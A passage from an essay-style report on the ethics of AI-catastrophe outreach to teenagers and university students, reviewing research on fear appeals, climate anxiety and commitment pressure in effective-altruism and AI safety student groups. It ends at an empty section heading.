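*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that, under this model, people who see a serious threat and a workable remedy try to control the danger by looking for information and planning to act. Those who see a serious threat and no remedy try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

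The model fits tetanus well. A leaflet can frighten readers about infected wounds and tell them that a vaccine prevents the disease, and readers who get vaccinated can stop worrying. A 15-year-old who has just heard that AI might kill everyone has no comparable way to protect herself. She can't align an AI system, and she probably suspects that signing a petition won't stop anyone from building one. If the model is right, she is likely to try to control her fear instead of the danger. A pupil who jokes that we're all dead anyway, or calls the whole thing rubbish, may be frightened, and a teacher who mistakes this for boredom and plays a more alarming clip will make matters worse.

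### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The last column of the table gives this percentage for the other results.

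| Samples | Number | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Share of comparison group the average recipient passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 61% |
| Message said the action works or that people can do it | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 67% |
| Message said neither | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 58% |
| University students | 145 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 63% |
| High school students | 17 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.60 | 64% |
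| Children | 13 | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.53 | 60% |

Fear seems to persuade teenagers about as well as it persuades students, but there are few samples of children, and it is possible that fear doesn't persuade them at all.

These figures measure persuasion only. In the 71 samples where researchers also asked people how frightened they were, the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation (d = 1.00) but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by less than a third as much (d = 0.30). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but they counted only pushing people away from the recommendation as backfiring, so a message that led someone to quit smoking but gave them nightmares for a month would count as a success.

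One of their smaller analyses compared strongly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found that the stronger messages did no better (d = −0.05). The interval is wide, from −0.34 to 0.24, but the result gives organisers little reason to add a more harrowing film about AI, even if their only aim is to persuade.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which reassurances help. Across 158 comparisons they found a similar overall effect (0.31). Only statements that the recommended action works reliably increased it. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference, although just one of the 84 manuscripts had varied that message on its own. This is awkward for anyone who speaks to teenagers about AI, because it is easy to tell them truthfully that they can write to their representative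 but hard to tell them truthfully that it will work.

Speakers are commonly advised to give a frightened audience something to do. The experiments show that a promising action makes people more likely to comply, but they don't show that it makes them less distressed. An organiser who offers a petition as comfort also makes the appeal more effective.

Health topics made up 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed. Only 8% of the samples included 13- to 18-year-olds, while 49% included 18- to 22-year-olds, so the evidence covers first-year students much better than school pupils. For teenagers, the closest recent work is on vaping. *Evidence synthesis of effective e-cigarette prevention messages for adolescents and young adults*, a review of 30 studies, concluded that stressing the harm to health was the most effective approach. That finding may not apply to AI catastrophe, because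 teenagers can refuse to vape but have no similar way to protect themselves from a catastrophe.

Researchers dispute even the health findings on fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some researchers think these appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the one study that measured behaviour found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on two large reviews of fear appeals, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015).

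### Nuclear war in the classroom

Americans had a similar argument in the early 1980s over teaching about nuclear war in schools. In 1983 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, worked with the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, and its Massachusetts affiliate to publish *Choices*, a junior high school unit on conflict and nuclear war. That July President Reagan told a rival union's convention that such material seemed to aim more at frightening and brainwashing children than at balanced debate. Supporters of nuclear education answered that children were already frightened and that not discussing the subject left them to cope with the fear alone.

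Researchers had some evidence that children were afraid of nuclear war. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to more than a thousand pupils for the American Psychiatric Association, and many of the answers were bleak. But the pupils weren't a representative sample, and asking about nuclear war encourages answers about it. Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist who preferred long conversations to questionnaires, found the fear mainly among children of well-off parents who were active in the peace movement. Those children may have picked up the fear from their parents, or they may have been better informed. None of these researchers compared the same pupils before and after a unit like *Choices*, so their work couldn't show whether such lessons reduce or increase fear.

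Reagan complained that the material was both slanted and frightening. Even a scrupulously fair lesson can terrify students, so a school that has corrected the slant still has to address the fear.

### What climate surveys can and can't show

Climate change is the more recent precedent, and researchers have studied it far more. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks et al., 2021) reports a May and June 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 75% said the future was frightening. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Overall, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", ranging from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. Among those who talked to others about climate change, 48% said someone had ignored or dismissed them.

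Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show how climate anxiety affects mental health, because they didn't measure mental health. They wrote their own questions because they lacked suitable standard ones, and many of these allowed only yes, no or "prefer not to say", a format that can exaggerate agreement. The campaign organisation Avaaz paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis.

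The survey also found that people who felt betrayed by governments tended to worry more (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match). Hickman and colleagues argue from such results that governments' failures contribute to young people's distress. They may be right, but anxious people may also judge governments more harshly, or regularly reading bad news may cause both the worry and the sense of betrayal. The correlation between worry and harm to daily life was only 0.22, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other.

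Surveys of AI safety groups will have trouble showing whether the groups worry their members or attract people who are already worried. *Hope, Coping and Eco-Anxiety*, a small Australian study, leaves the same question open for climate worry. Group members scored 3.76 on a four-point scale and non-members 2.76. The interviews in *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change* give slightly stronger evidence that learning about a threat can cause anxiety, because young people who saw themselves as activists often traced theirs to a moment when they became acutely aware of the climate crisis. A 16-year-old remembered the dread she had felt in middle school, when she thought she would die within a few years unless she went vegan. She had turned a true warning into a false and much more frightening one, and apparently no adult had noticed in time.

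A school could learn more than these surveys show by teaching a unit to a randomly chosen half of its classes this term and to the rest next term, and asking all the students about worry and sleep between the two terms.

Children's fear also varies with place and time. In a 2009 Swedish survey, 70% of children said they worried little or not at all about climate change. Thirteen years later, 70% of the children and adolescents interviewed in the Galápagos expressed fear or worry, according to *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*.

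Clinicians who write about climate distress mostly favour talking to children about climate change. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* argues that keeping the knowledge from them is "neither possible nor right", and cites a survey in which 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists had seen young people distressed about the environment. In *'There's no helpline'*, people who work with youth mental health services said that some worry was healthy. The introduction to *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* says that anxiety can help people act when they also have hope and ways of coping, but can also paralyse them. In *Children's Coping in Disasters*, the ways of coping include acting on the problem, admitting the danger while finding some meaning or hope in it, and avoiding the problem, which is the only one of the three that is easy for a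 child to do alone.

### What young people fear about AI

Many young people surveyed in 2026 were uneasy about AI, mostly for reasons other than extinction. In June, 73% of Americans under 30 thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that they were also the age group most likely to say that AI will harm society and themselves. In a BBC survey of 4,500 people aged 13 to 16, 36% worried that AI would eliminate their planned career, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Anxiety Among Teens as 36% Worry It Will Take Their Jobs*.

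Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of Generation Z for the Walton Family Foundation. In it, 42% said AI made them anxious, 31% said it made them angry (up nine points in a year), and only 18% felt hopeful. Anxiety was much more common among those who never used AI (60%) than among daily users (28%), according to Gizmodo's *Gen Z's Use of AI Is Plateauing*. This may be because using AI reduces anxiety or because anxious people avoid it.

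None of these figures measures how many young people are afraid that AI will kill them, and the Pew and Gallup surveys came before Jacob Coxon's warning reached a very large audience. The evidence on that fear is mostly testimony, such as that of the young EA member who thought discussions of AI safety had worsened their mental health. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience how likely catastrophe was and how sure they felt, but not whether they were frightened. Nobody seems to have followed a class of teenagers for even a month after a lesson on AI catastrophe, so for now organisers have to reason by analogy from vaccines, nuclear war and climate change.

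### Whether extinction messages move people

Some people who want stronger rules on AI doubt that warnings of extinction work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings mobilise people poorly. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose polling pointed the same way. In October 2025 the foundation tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

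According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group. But in the paper's results, it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, the group closest in age to first-year students. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still affect people. Choosing a message in a survey also doesn't show that someone would act on it, for example by signing a petition.

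Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score: people shut out reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They concede that they have no experiments showing that these effects apply to AI. The first explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that people respond to reminders of death by defending their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions they had derived from this theory about messages that mention death, and found support for none.

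*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it stirred public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that millions of people in 1983 remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through anything resembling an AI takeover.

One of their footnotes is more useful to teachers than their main argument. They point out that the AI safety community consists of people who responded to warnings of mortal danger by taking action, and that such people may be unusual. If so, organisers are poor judges of how their talk will feel to a newcomer, because the people who were only frightened never joined.

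Talking about jobs instead, as some recommend for campaigns, would not spare young people much distress. In Seismic's polling, 60% of students feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. An organiser who talked about jobs to build support for measures against extinction would also be hiding the purpose of the session, as SHIC did.

### What organisers write about distressed members

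Some AI safety groups already expect distress. In early 2025 a university organiser collected advice from a Berkeley workshop in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*. The organiser describes students juggling coursework with "the fear of you and everyone you love dying soon", and thinks emotional support could become a group's most important function. The guide recommends that leaders talk openly about how the subject affects them, take visible breaks, plan social events unrelated to AI and leave time in meetings for personal check-ins.

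Most of this advice is kind and sensible, but the writer justifies it by saying that a healthy community is more likely to keep the focus and energy it needs to have an impact. A student who will never contribute anything needs support just as much. Friends who share a fear understand it well but are badly placed to question it, and the writer doesn't mention a counsellor, a tutor or anyone else outside the group.

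The same post reports a forecaster's odds for the arrival of AI that could do nearly all remote work: 19% for 2025, 19% for 2026 and 12% for 2027. A student who read this in early 2025 would have seen a 38% chance of it arriving by the end of 2026. By December 2026 it hadn't arrived. That doesn't refute the forecast, which left a 62% chance that it would arrive later or never, but a student who thought it was sure to arrive by then may have spent two years dreading it. Organisers who quote dates should also say which earlier dates have passed.

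PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. A single crime can't show that outreach makes violence more likely, even if the attacker shared the movement's fears. Very many people have heard the same arguments without harming anyone. The attack is still a good reason for organisers to say early and plainly that they reject violence, and to know whom to tell if a member starts talking about stopping somebody by force.

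### Before, during and after a session

Organisers can draw several practices from this evidence. Nobody has tested them on AI catastrophe arguments, so the reasons to adopt them are that they follow from what is known and take little effort.

Stronger fear doesn't seem to persuade better, so an organiser loses little by leaving out a film depicting the last day and explaining the argument in ordinary speech. There should be time for questions afterwards, so sessions shouldn't be held in the last ten minutes of a Friday or on the final night of a camp. Each session should cover doubts about the argument as well as the danger, even if the subject is spread over two weeks to make it gentler, because some pupils will miss the second week and others will look up the ending after the first session.

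A warning before the lesson is worth giving because it lets students choose whether to take part, though it probably won't make the lesson less upsetting. Experiments on trigger warnings have mostly found that they don't reduce distress and slightly raise anxiety in advance. A student whose brother has just died may not want to spend a morning on human extinction, and should be able to say so privately and do something else. The wording should be dull, for instance: "Tomorrow we'll discuss whether AI could ever become a danger to humanity. If you'd rather not, come and see me." A warning should not be used to attract students by promising the most terrifying hour of their lives.

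Realistic actions are harder to suggest. Adults should not tell a 15-year-old that her letter will save the world. They can say that one letter rarely changes a law, that many letters sometimes do, and that she is free to write in favour of faster development if that is what she thinks. Organisers can check whether an action would also suit pupils who disagree with the speaker. If it would not, it belongs in a campaign. Adults can also honestly suggest learning how AI systems work, which replaces vague dread with something a pupil can understand.

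Doing nothing should also be an acceptable response. Half of the young people whom Hickman and colleagues surveyed felt guilty about climate change, and a 12-year-old in the interviews felt guilty for having done little to prevent it. A list of things to do can burden a child who is already afraid.

Organisers should tell students who they can talk to afterwards, where and when, instead of just inviting them to "reach out". For a school class, this person should be a teacher or counsellor at the school, since a visiting speaker will leave after the session. One interviewee in *'There's no helpline'* called climate change "an unknown land", and many school counsellors will feel the same about superintelligence, so the organiser should give them a plain one-page explanation beforehand. In a student society, this person should have no stake in whether the student stays a member.

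Follow-up matters most because it can reveal reactions that a speaker can't see. In Public Health Post's *Navigating Climate Anxiety Through Action*, a writer recalls seeing a frightening presentation on climate change at age ten. The writer doesn't regret seeing it but wishes someone had explained that such anxiety was common and that people could still act. About a week after a session, a teacher could ask every pupil to write down what they now think might happen and whether it has bothered them. Asking everyone means anxious pupils don't have to volunteer, and it would have revealed the 16-year-old's belief about veganism. An emailed survey isn't adequate, as SHIC found.

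If a pupil still isn't sleeping after a couple of weeks, the school should involve a parent and a professional. Stricter reporting duties apply when a minor is at risk. For a first-year student, the organiser can offer to walk with them to the counselling service, and should ask before telling anyone else. Speakers shouldn't give the talk to minors unless they're sure a responsible adult will see the pupils again that week.

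### Whether softening the message is dishonest

People who take the danger seriously may object to efforts to limit distress. If Evan Hubinger is right, they can argue, a calm pupil hasn't understood, and a teacher who sets out to keep the class calm is misleading the pupils.

The objection is right about some kinds of softening. A teacher changes the claim by saying that AI "could cause problems" when the claim is that it could kill everyone, or by leaving out that people inside AI companies are worried. But a doctor telling a 15-year-old about a serious illness can choose a quiet room, stop for questions and book another appointment without changing the diagnosis. The practices above work in the same way. A fair test is whether a pupil who later read everything the teacher had read would feel misled.

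A more careful objector might reply, with some justification, that vividness is part of the truth, because "extinction" is an abstract word and the death of your sister isn't. But one plain sentence saying that everybody would die, including everyone in the room, gives pupils the meaning, and at 16 they can bear to hear it. Showing them ten minutes of footage would frighten them more without telling them anything new.

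Fear of AI is also less useful in a pupil than in a minister, who can change a law. A pupil's fear barely changes the odds of catastrophe, whichever experts are right about them. Knowing about the danger may help her choose what to study or how to vote, so she has a claim to that knowledge, but distress doesn't help her make those choices.

Cancelling a lesson because it needs a warning and a counsellor, as critics may suggest, would leave pupils to deal alone with whatever they have already seen on their phones. But the critics have a point that precautions should be proportionate. A computing teacher who spends five minutes answering a question about killer robots doesn't need to send a letter home, and sending one would make the class think something dreadful had just happened.

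The hardest case is a 12-year-old who asks, "Are we all going to die?" A teacher could answer that some experts are really worried, that most of the researchers in a big survey thought it unlikely, that nobody knows for certain, and that it is the job of grown-ups to sort it out. Every part of this answer will hold up if the child checks it. The teacher should then ask what the child has heard.

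## Pressure to commit

Commitment pressure means social, emotional or material inducements that lead someone to commit without having weighed the decision. Even if a first-year student hears the catastrophe argument from a calm, fair-minded speaker, she may be running the group that taught it to her within a few months. She may have thought hard about every step, but free trips, new friends and a wish not to let anyone down can also lead people to do the same. Organisers can exert this pressure without meaning to, and some have since written that they did.

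### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation is usually deliberate, and philosophers tend to place it somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that they disagree about what it consists of. Some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, typically because she doesn't notice it. This definition fits poorly with peer pressure and nagging, which most people would call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Others define it as trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or misdirected attention. This covers a guilt trip but not a friend who openly threatens to sulk.

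Another group of philosophers treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their standard example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and she takes it to stay on good terms with him, although she isn't convinced she needs it.

Several philosophers therefore count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. This leaves open what the two have in common, but organisers can still check each request by asking whether the student has a false belief about what she is agreeing to, and whether by refusing she would lose something unrelated to the merits of the request, such as a friendship.

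Sincere people can also manipulate using only true statements. Suppose an organiser knows that the International AI Safety Report found current systems unable to cause a loss of control, but never mentions it for fear that students will take too much comfort from it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls such an omission rational manipulation if the listeners have no compelling reason to expect it. He thinks it is usually wrong because it fails a "sunlight test", meaning that it wouldn't work if the listeners knew about it. He exempts salespeople, politicians and others whom listeners know to be advocates, as well as speakers who run out of time. The time exemption can cover an organiser who has two minutes at a stall, but not one who leads a weekly discussion for two months.

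### The stall and the first conversation

Suppose the student stops at a stall at the freshers' fair, where university societies sign up newcomers. A friendly second-year tells her that AI may be the most important problem of her lifetime, offers her a free book and asks for her email address. She knows almost nothing about the group, but at worst she will get an unwanted newsletter, and she can refuse without consequence.

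Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) describes what put Hawking and several friends off EA groups. Some organisers introduced newcomers to EA by reading from prepared scripts. One friend said he would "run far" from anyone who tried to recruit him with a speech that someone else had written. A script can keep a nervous volunteer from getting the facts wrong, but it becomes manipulative when the volunteer passes it off as a spontaneous chat.

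Free books also drew suspicion. A Cambridge organiser replied to Hawking that colleagues at a nearby table had overheard about ten groups of three people calling EA a cult, out of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. Some outsiders had said that the books, all by longstanding members, felt like doctrine. Another commenter thought a few sarcastic teenagers weren't a reason to change much, and a third had collected more than 50 free books at other college events. The giveaway seems fairly harmless on its own. A group in Boston has avoided the problem by lending its books.

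A week later the student goes for an hour's walk with a committee member, who asks her many questions about her subject, her worries and her plans. She probably takes this for a friendly chat, while he may also be judging how promising she is. Hawking reported that some committees logged such conversations, without asking, in the kind of software companies use to track potential customers. A student whose conversation is logged this way misunderstands what she has agreed to. One organiser admitted to Hawking that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. This fits a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a manipulator presses on what he takes to be the manipulable features of someone's motivation.

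One of Hawking's commenters defended keeping records if organisers do it openly. Organisers would ask students what they want to hear about, say that they are keeping a note, and delete it on request. This addresses most of the objection. Organisers also shouldn't write anything they wouldn't want the student to read.

### The introductory fellowship

The student then joins an introductory fellowship, which takes a few hours a week for most of a term. Leaving is now a little harder, because it means disappointing a facilitator she likes. She knows the topics in advance but may not know which conclusion the facilitator hopes she will reach.

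Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) is the fullest account of this stage. Banerjee joined Columbia University's EA group as a first-year student, became its president and resigned after a year. He gives a deliberately exaggerated description of a course that began with charity and animals and turned to the end of the world in week four. Week five covered longtermism, the view that people alive today should care greatly about those who will live in the far future, and week six covered AI. In week seven, facilitators asked participants what they thought, then lectured anyone who criticised EA. In week eight, they urged everyone to go to conferences and retreats.

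At the end of one course Banerjee asked his five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety, though neither of those two knew much about AI. He pushed the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and later thought he should have helped them examine how they had reached that view instead. He didn't follow up with the other three, so although nobody was punished for their answer, the participants who agreed with him got more of his attention.

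One of Hawking's friends had a similar experience elsewhere. In the first session, the organisers invited criticism of the basic arguments, and he offered some. They thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and went on to build on the claims he doubted. A student in such a group can learn that objections change nothing, even if nobody penalises the student for raising them.

The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that trains and funds organisers, told Banerjee that others shared these complaints. She said the most common reason her team declined to support a group was that its would-be organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the main arguments about them. Her team had earlier required at least one organiser of each new group in its mentoring programme to have spent at least 25 hours engaging with EA ideas. That is roughly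 the length of one introductory course, and it leaves a facilitator poorly equipped to answer a well-read sceptic.

James, of the Global Challenges Project, told Hawking that most leaders were overstretched students who talked to people who already agreed with them because it was easier. He doubted that many were chasing a target for "highly engaged" members, as Hawking feared. He is probably right about their motives, but in either case a sceptical newcomer gets no reply, and after several years a group run this way will have few members who disagree.

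Banerjee also suspected that he had overestimated how much facilitators influence people. Those who became most involved may have shared EA's outlook before they arrived. If so, the course mostly identified students who were already sympathetic, and a student who leaves may conclude that she never belonged.

### The retreat

The next invitation is to a residential weekend or a conference, often with travel paid. EA organisers flew Banerjee to San Francisco for a large conference three months after he got involved, and he had about 30 one-to-one conversations there. He went straight on to a retreat for people building longtermist groups, where he heard many ideas he knew nothing about and mostly nodded. He told himself not to change his mind too much, but nearly everyone he met said AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. It took him several months to conclude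 that he had been duped.

Banerjee thinks the setting was a large part of why he was persuaded. Participants were among strangers in an unfamiliar place, so they felt exposed when they disagreed. They heard confident claims for days and had no time to look anything up, because the purpose of the event was to talk to people. By the time he could check the claims, he already believed them and was looking for reasons to stop. He accepts that the ideas may be true but objects to how he came to hold them, and his objection would stand even if every speaker had been honest.

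Refusing is much harder once a student has travelled to the event. If she has second thoughts on the first evening, she is far from home, on a ticket somebody else bought, among people she hopes to impress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a view that manipulators can exploit worn-down resistance to get people to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. An organiser who schedules the session on "your next steps" for the final night, after three days of little sleep, exploits students' tiredness in this way, even if nobody planned it.

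The head of CEA's groups team agreed that the results of retreats vary widely but disputed that retreats work mainly by disabling people's judgement. She argued that students rarely get two clear days to think about large questions, and that at a retreat they meet people who have acted on their own answers. She had often felt out of place at her first retreats but didn't regret going. She strongly recommended having other communities to return to, which may be a participant's best protection.

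Banerjee's own experience also shows that a retreat doesn't always persuade people. He ran one for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and convinced none of them to take EA seriously. It is more troubling that he felt he had failed, although he knew that convincing people wasn't supposed to be the goal.

### Running the group

Soon after the retreat, Banerjee became president. Hawking found it odd that people who had known about EA for less than a year were running groups with considerable money. For the student in this example, the offer is flattering and partly deserved. She now has to recruit others, and she has a reason to stay convinced, since being president would be awkward if she doubted the group's main claim.

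Pay adds to this pressure. Banerjee called his pay outrageous and said it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. Leaders of other Columbia clubs were volunteers, and he thought most EA organisers came from wealthy families. He proposed paying only those who needed it, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. A commenter argued that an organiser who expects better funding for promoting AI safety may unconsciously come to believe in it more, to avoid feeling hypocritical. A student who had helped restart another university's club was quite certain that lying about prioritising AI safety would secure CEA money, but wasn't willing to do it.

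In her reply, the head of CEA's groups team said that most of the pay came from Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which CEA didn't run. CEA paid some smaller stipends, which organisers now had to ask for. It held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that organisers had done the required work, and was considering dropping stipends altogether. She had needed the money herself as a student, because she would otherwise have spent the time on part-time jobs. Need seems the strongest argument for paying anyone. But holding back part of the stipend makes it expensive to resign in November. CEA could check the work just as well by paying organisers monthly for what they have already done.

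### How far the testimony reaches

Banerjee writes mostly about one campus and knows of other groups through conversations with organisers at selective American universities. He admits that his tone is more aggressive than he intended. Hawking relies on personal experience and that of a few friends. Former members who are angry or disappointed are more likely to write such posts than those who enjoyed the course, and neither post can show how common the problems were.

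The accounts support one another, so it is reasonable to conclude that these pressures arose in several groups. A student elsewhere told Banerjee of an almost identical experience. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. About two and a half years after Hawking's post, a mid-career newcomer commented that most of its points still applied. However, a commenter who had talked to organisers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and other universities found them well aware that keenness isn't the same as ability, and several people asked for proper surveys in place of anecdotes.

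AI safety groups have inherited much of the format, but their practices varied in 2025 and 2026. MacAskill suggested in 2023 that AI safety should become a movement of its own, and groups that advertise AI as their topic avoid one way of misleading students. Students who join Georgia Tech's six-week fellowship, for example, don't sign up expecting a course on malaria and end up discussing extinction.

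Other pressures may be worse in a specialist group. At Columbia, a student who doubted the AI argument could in principle work on animal welfare, but in an AI safety group she would be doubting the group's purpose. People who expect catastrophe soon also find dissent harder to tolerate. MacAskill pointed out that to them, someone who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful". The 2025 guide for groups that expect AI to advance very quickly also recommended that they become a main source of emotional support, so a member who leaves could lose that as well. There seems to be no insider account of such a group as detailed as Banerjee's. These points are reasons to look for problems, not evidence of them.

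### Experiments on escalating requests

Psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to accept a large request after a small one, a method called the foot-in-the-door technique. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic study in 1966. In one experiment, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and three days later asked them to let five or six men spend two hours counting the products in their homes. In the other, one person made a small request of householders, and two weeks later a different person asked them to put a large, badly lettered road-safety sign in the front yard.

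| What the researchers did first | Later request | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers to a few survey questions, and put them to those who agreed | Men in the home | 52.8% |
| Asked for answers, but never put the questions | Men in the home | 33.3% |
| Described the survey and asked for nothing | Men in the home | 27.8% |
| Nothing | Men in the home | 22% |
| Asked for a small road-safety sign in a window | Large sign in the yard | 76% |
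| Asked for a small sign or signature on a different subject, or a signature on road safety | Large sign in the yard | 47% |
| Nothing | Large sign in the yard | Under 20% |

Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had approached, including those who refused the small request, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out. Textbooks nevertheless usually present the results as the effect of agreeing to it. In the telephone experiment, only about two-thirds agreed to answer questions, and none of the others let the men in later. The 52.8% who agreed to the visit must therefore all have come from that two-thirds, which means that about 79% of that group agreed. They were presumably more obliging to begin with. If the group also included everyone who would have let the men in anyway, its starting rate would have been about 33%, so the small request seems to have raised the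 rate from about 33% to 79%.

Later researchers found a much weaker effect for the foot-in-the-door technique. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, put the correlation between the technique and agreement at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of everyone asked says yes, that means roughly 58% agree after a small first request and 42% without one. The effect also required a cause that benefits other people, which AI safety groups have. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

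A small first request can even backfire. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the mixed results to several processes that can work against each other. People who have helped once may see themselves as helpful and want to be consistent, but they may also resent someone who keeps asking. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) builds on earlier findings that people resist when the second request follows too soon, though the 1984 meta-analysis found that the delay made no difference.

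The low-ball procedure is a related tactic that fits student groups more closely. Someone agrees to a request and then learns that it demands more than they thought. Burger and Caputo (2015) found that this reliably increases agreement, especially when people first agree in public and the added demand is small. An organiser follows this procedure by signing someone up for "a couple of hours a week" and then adding a weekly meeting and later a training weekend. An organiser also follows it by having everyone announce their plans to the room at the end of a retreat and emailing the details afterwards.

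The reverse sequence starts with a request so large that people refuse it, then offers a smaller one as a concession. It worked again on 410 people at the University of Cologne, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Across many studies, though, the effect is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* gives a correlation of 0.14 with saying yes and 0.08 with doing what was asked, and found that the technique worked better on students. An organiser who suggests leaving university and then settles for a retreat may be slightly more likely to get a yes than one who suggests only the retreat, and the student may feel relieved that the request wasn't larger.

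Even telling people that they can refuse may be a persuasion tactic. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments in which researchers added words such as "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. Overall, the phrase increased agreement by a moderate amount (0.44 on a scale much like the one used for fear appeals). In the seven studies with a low risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.11, and the true effect could easily be zero. Saying "no pressure!" therefore probably has little effect either way on whether a student agrees, and organisers shouldn't count it as a safeguard. What happens to a student who refuses matters much more.

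The subjects in these experiments learned little between requests, whereas a student who enjoyed a course has a good reason to want more of it. The experiments therefore don't show that a stall, a course and a retreat trap students. The sequence is worrying when a student agrees to the next step only because she agreed to the last one. Organisers can ask whether she would still accept the retreat or the committee post, knowing what she now knows about it, if it were the first thing they had asked of her.

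### What campus evangelists agreed

Evangelical Christians faced the same suspicion in the 1980s, when people often confused them with cults. InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, which works with students, consulted more than 70 Christian organisations and leaders on how to tell the two apart. One result was *A Code of Ethics for the Christian Evangelist* (1985), published in a journal on cults. Its signatories affirmed that everyone has critical faculties and certain inalienable rights, and promised to keep to ethical standards when trying to persuade people.

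A 1989 version, now published as InterVarsity's *A Code of Ethics for Christian Witness* (2012), commits campus evangelists to avoid emotional appeals that minimise reason and evidence. They must also avoid "fixed formulas" that get in the way of real dialogue, which would rule out the scripts Hawking disliked. An evangelist who sees someone representing the faith improperly must admonish them. This duty depends on colleagues being willing to criticise one another, but a student who complains can cite the code.

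ACREW's *Code of Ethics*, from campus religious workers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, is more specific about students. Members promise to "always identify the sponsorship and agenda of our program" in advertising and personal contact. They also promise to notice how much influence a student is willing to let them have, whether or not she says so, and to respect her choices even when they think those choices are against her interests. The code still allows "passionate persuasion".

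These are demanding promises from people who think a student's soul may be at stake. A student's choice about AI affects other people, but that is a weak reason to press her harder. One student's decision to join a group changes the overall danger very little, and evangelists also believe that a convert may go on to save others.

AI safety groups have more reason than churches to be open about their aims. Most students know what a church hopes for when it invites them to supper, but a student who comes to an AI reading group, perhaps for course credit, may reasonably take it for an academic activity.

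### Norms for organisers

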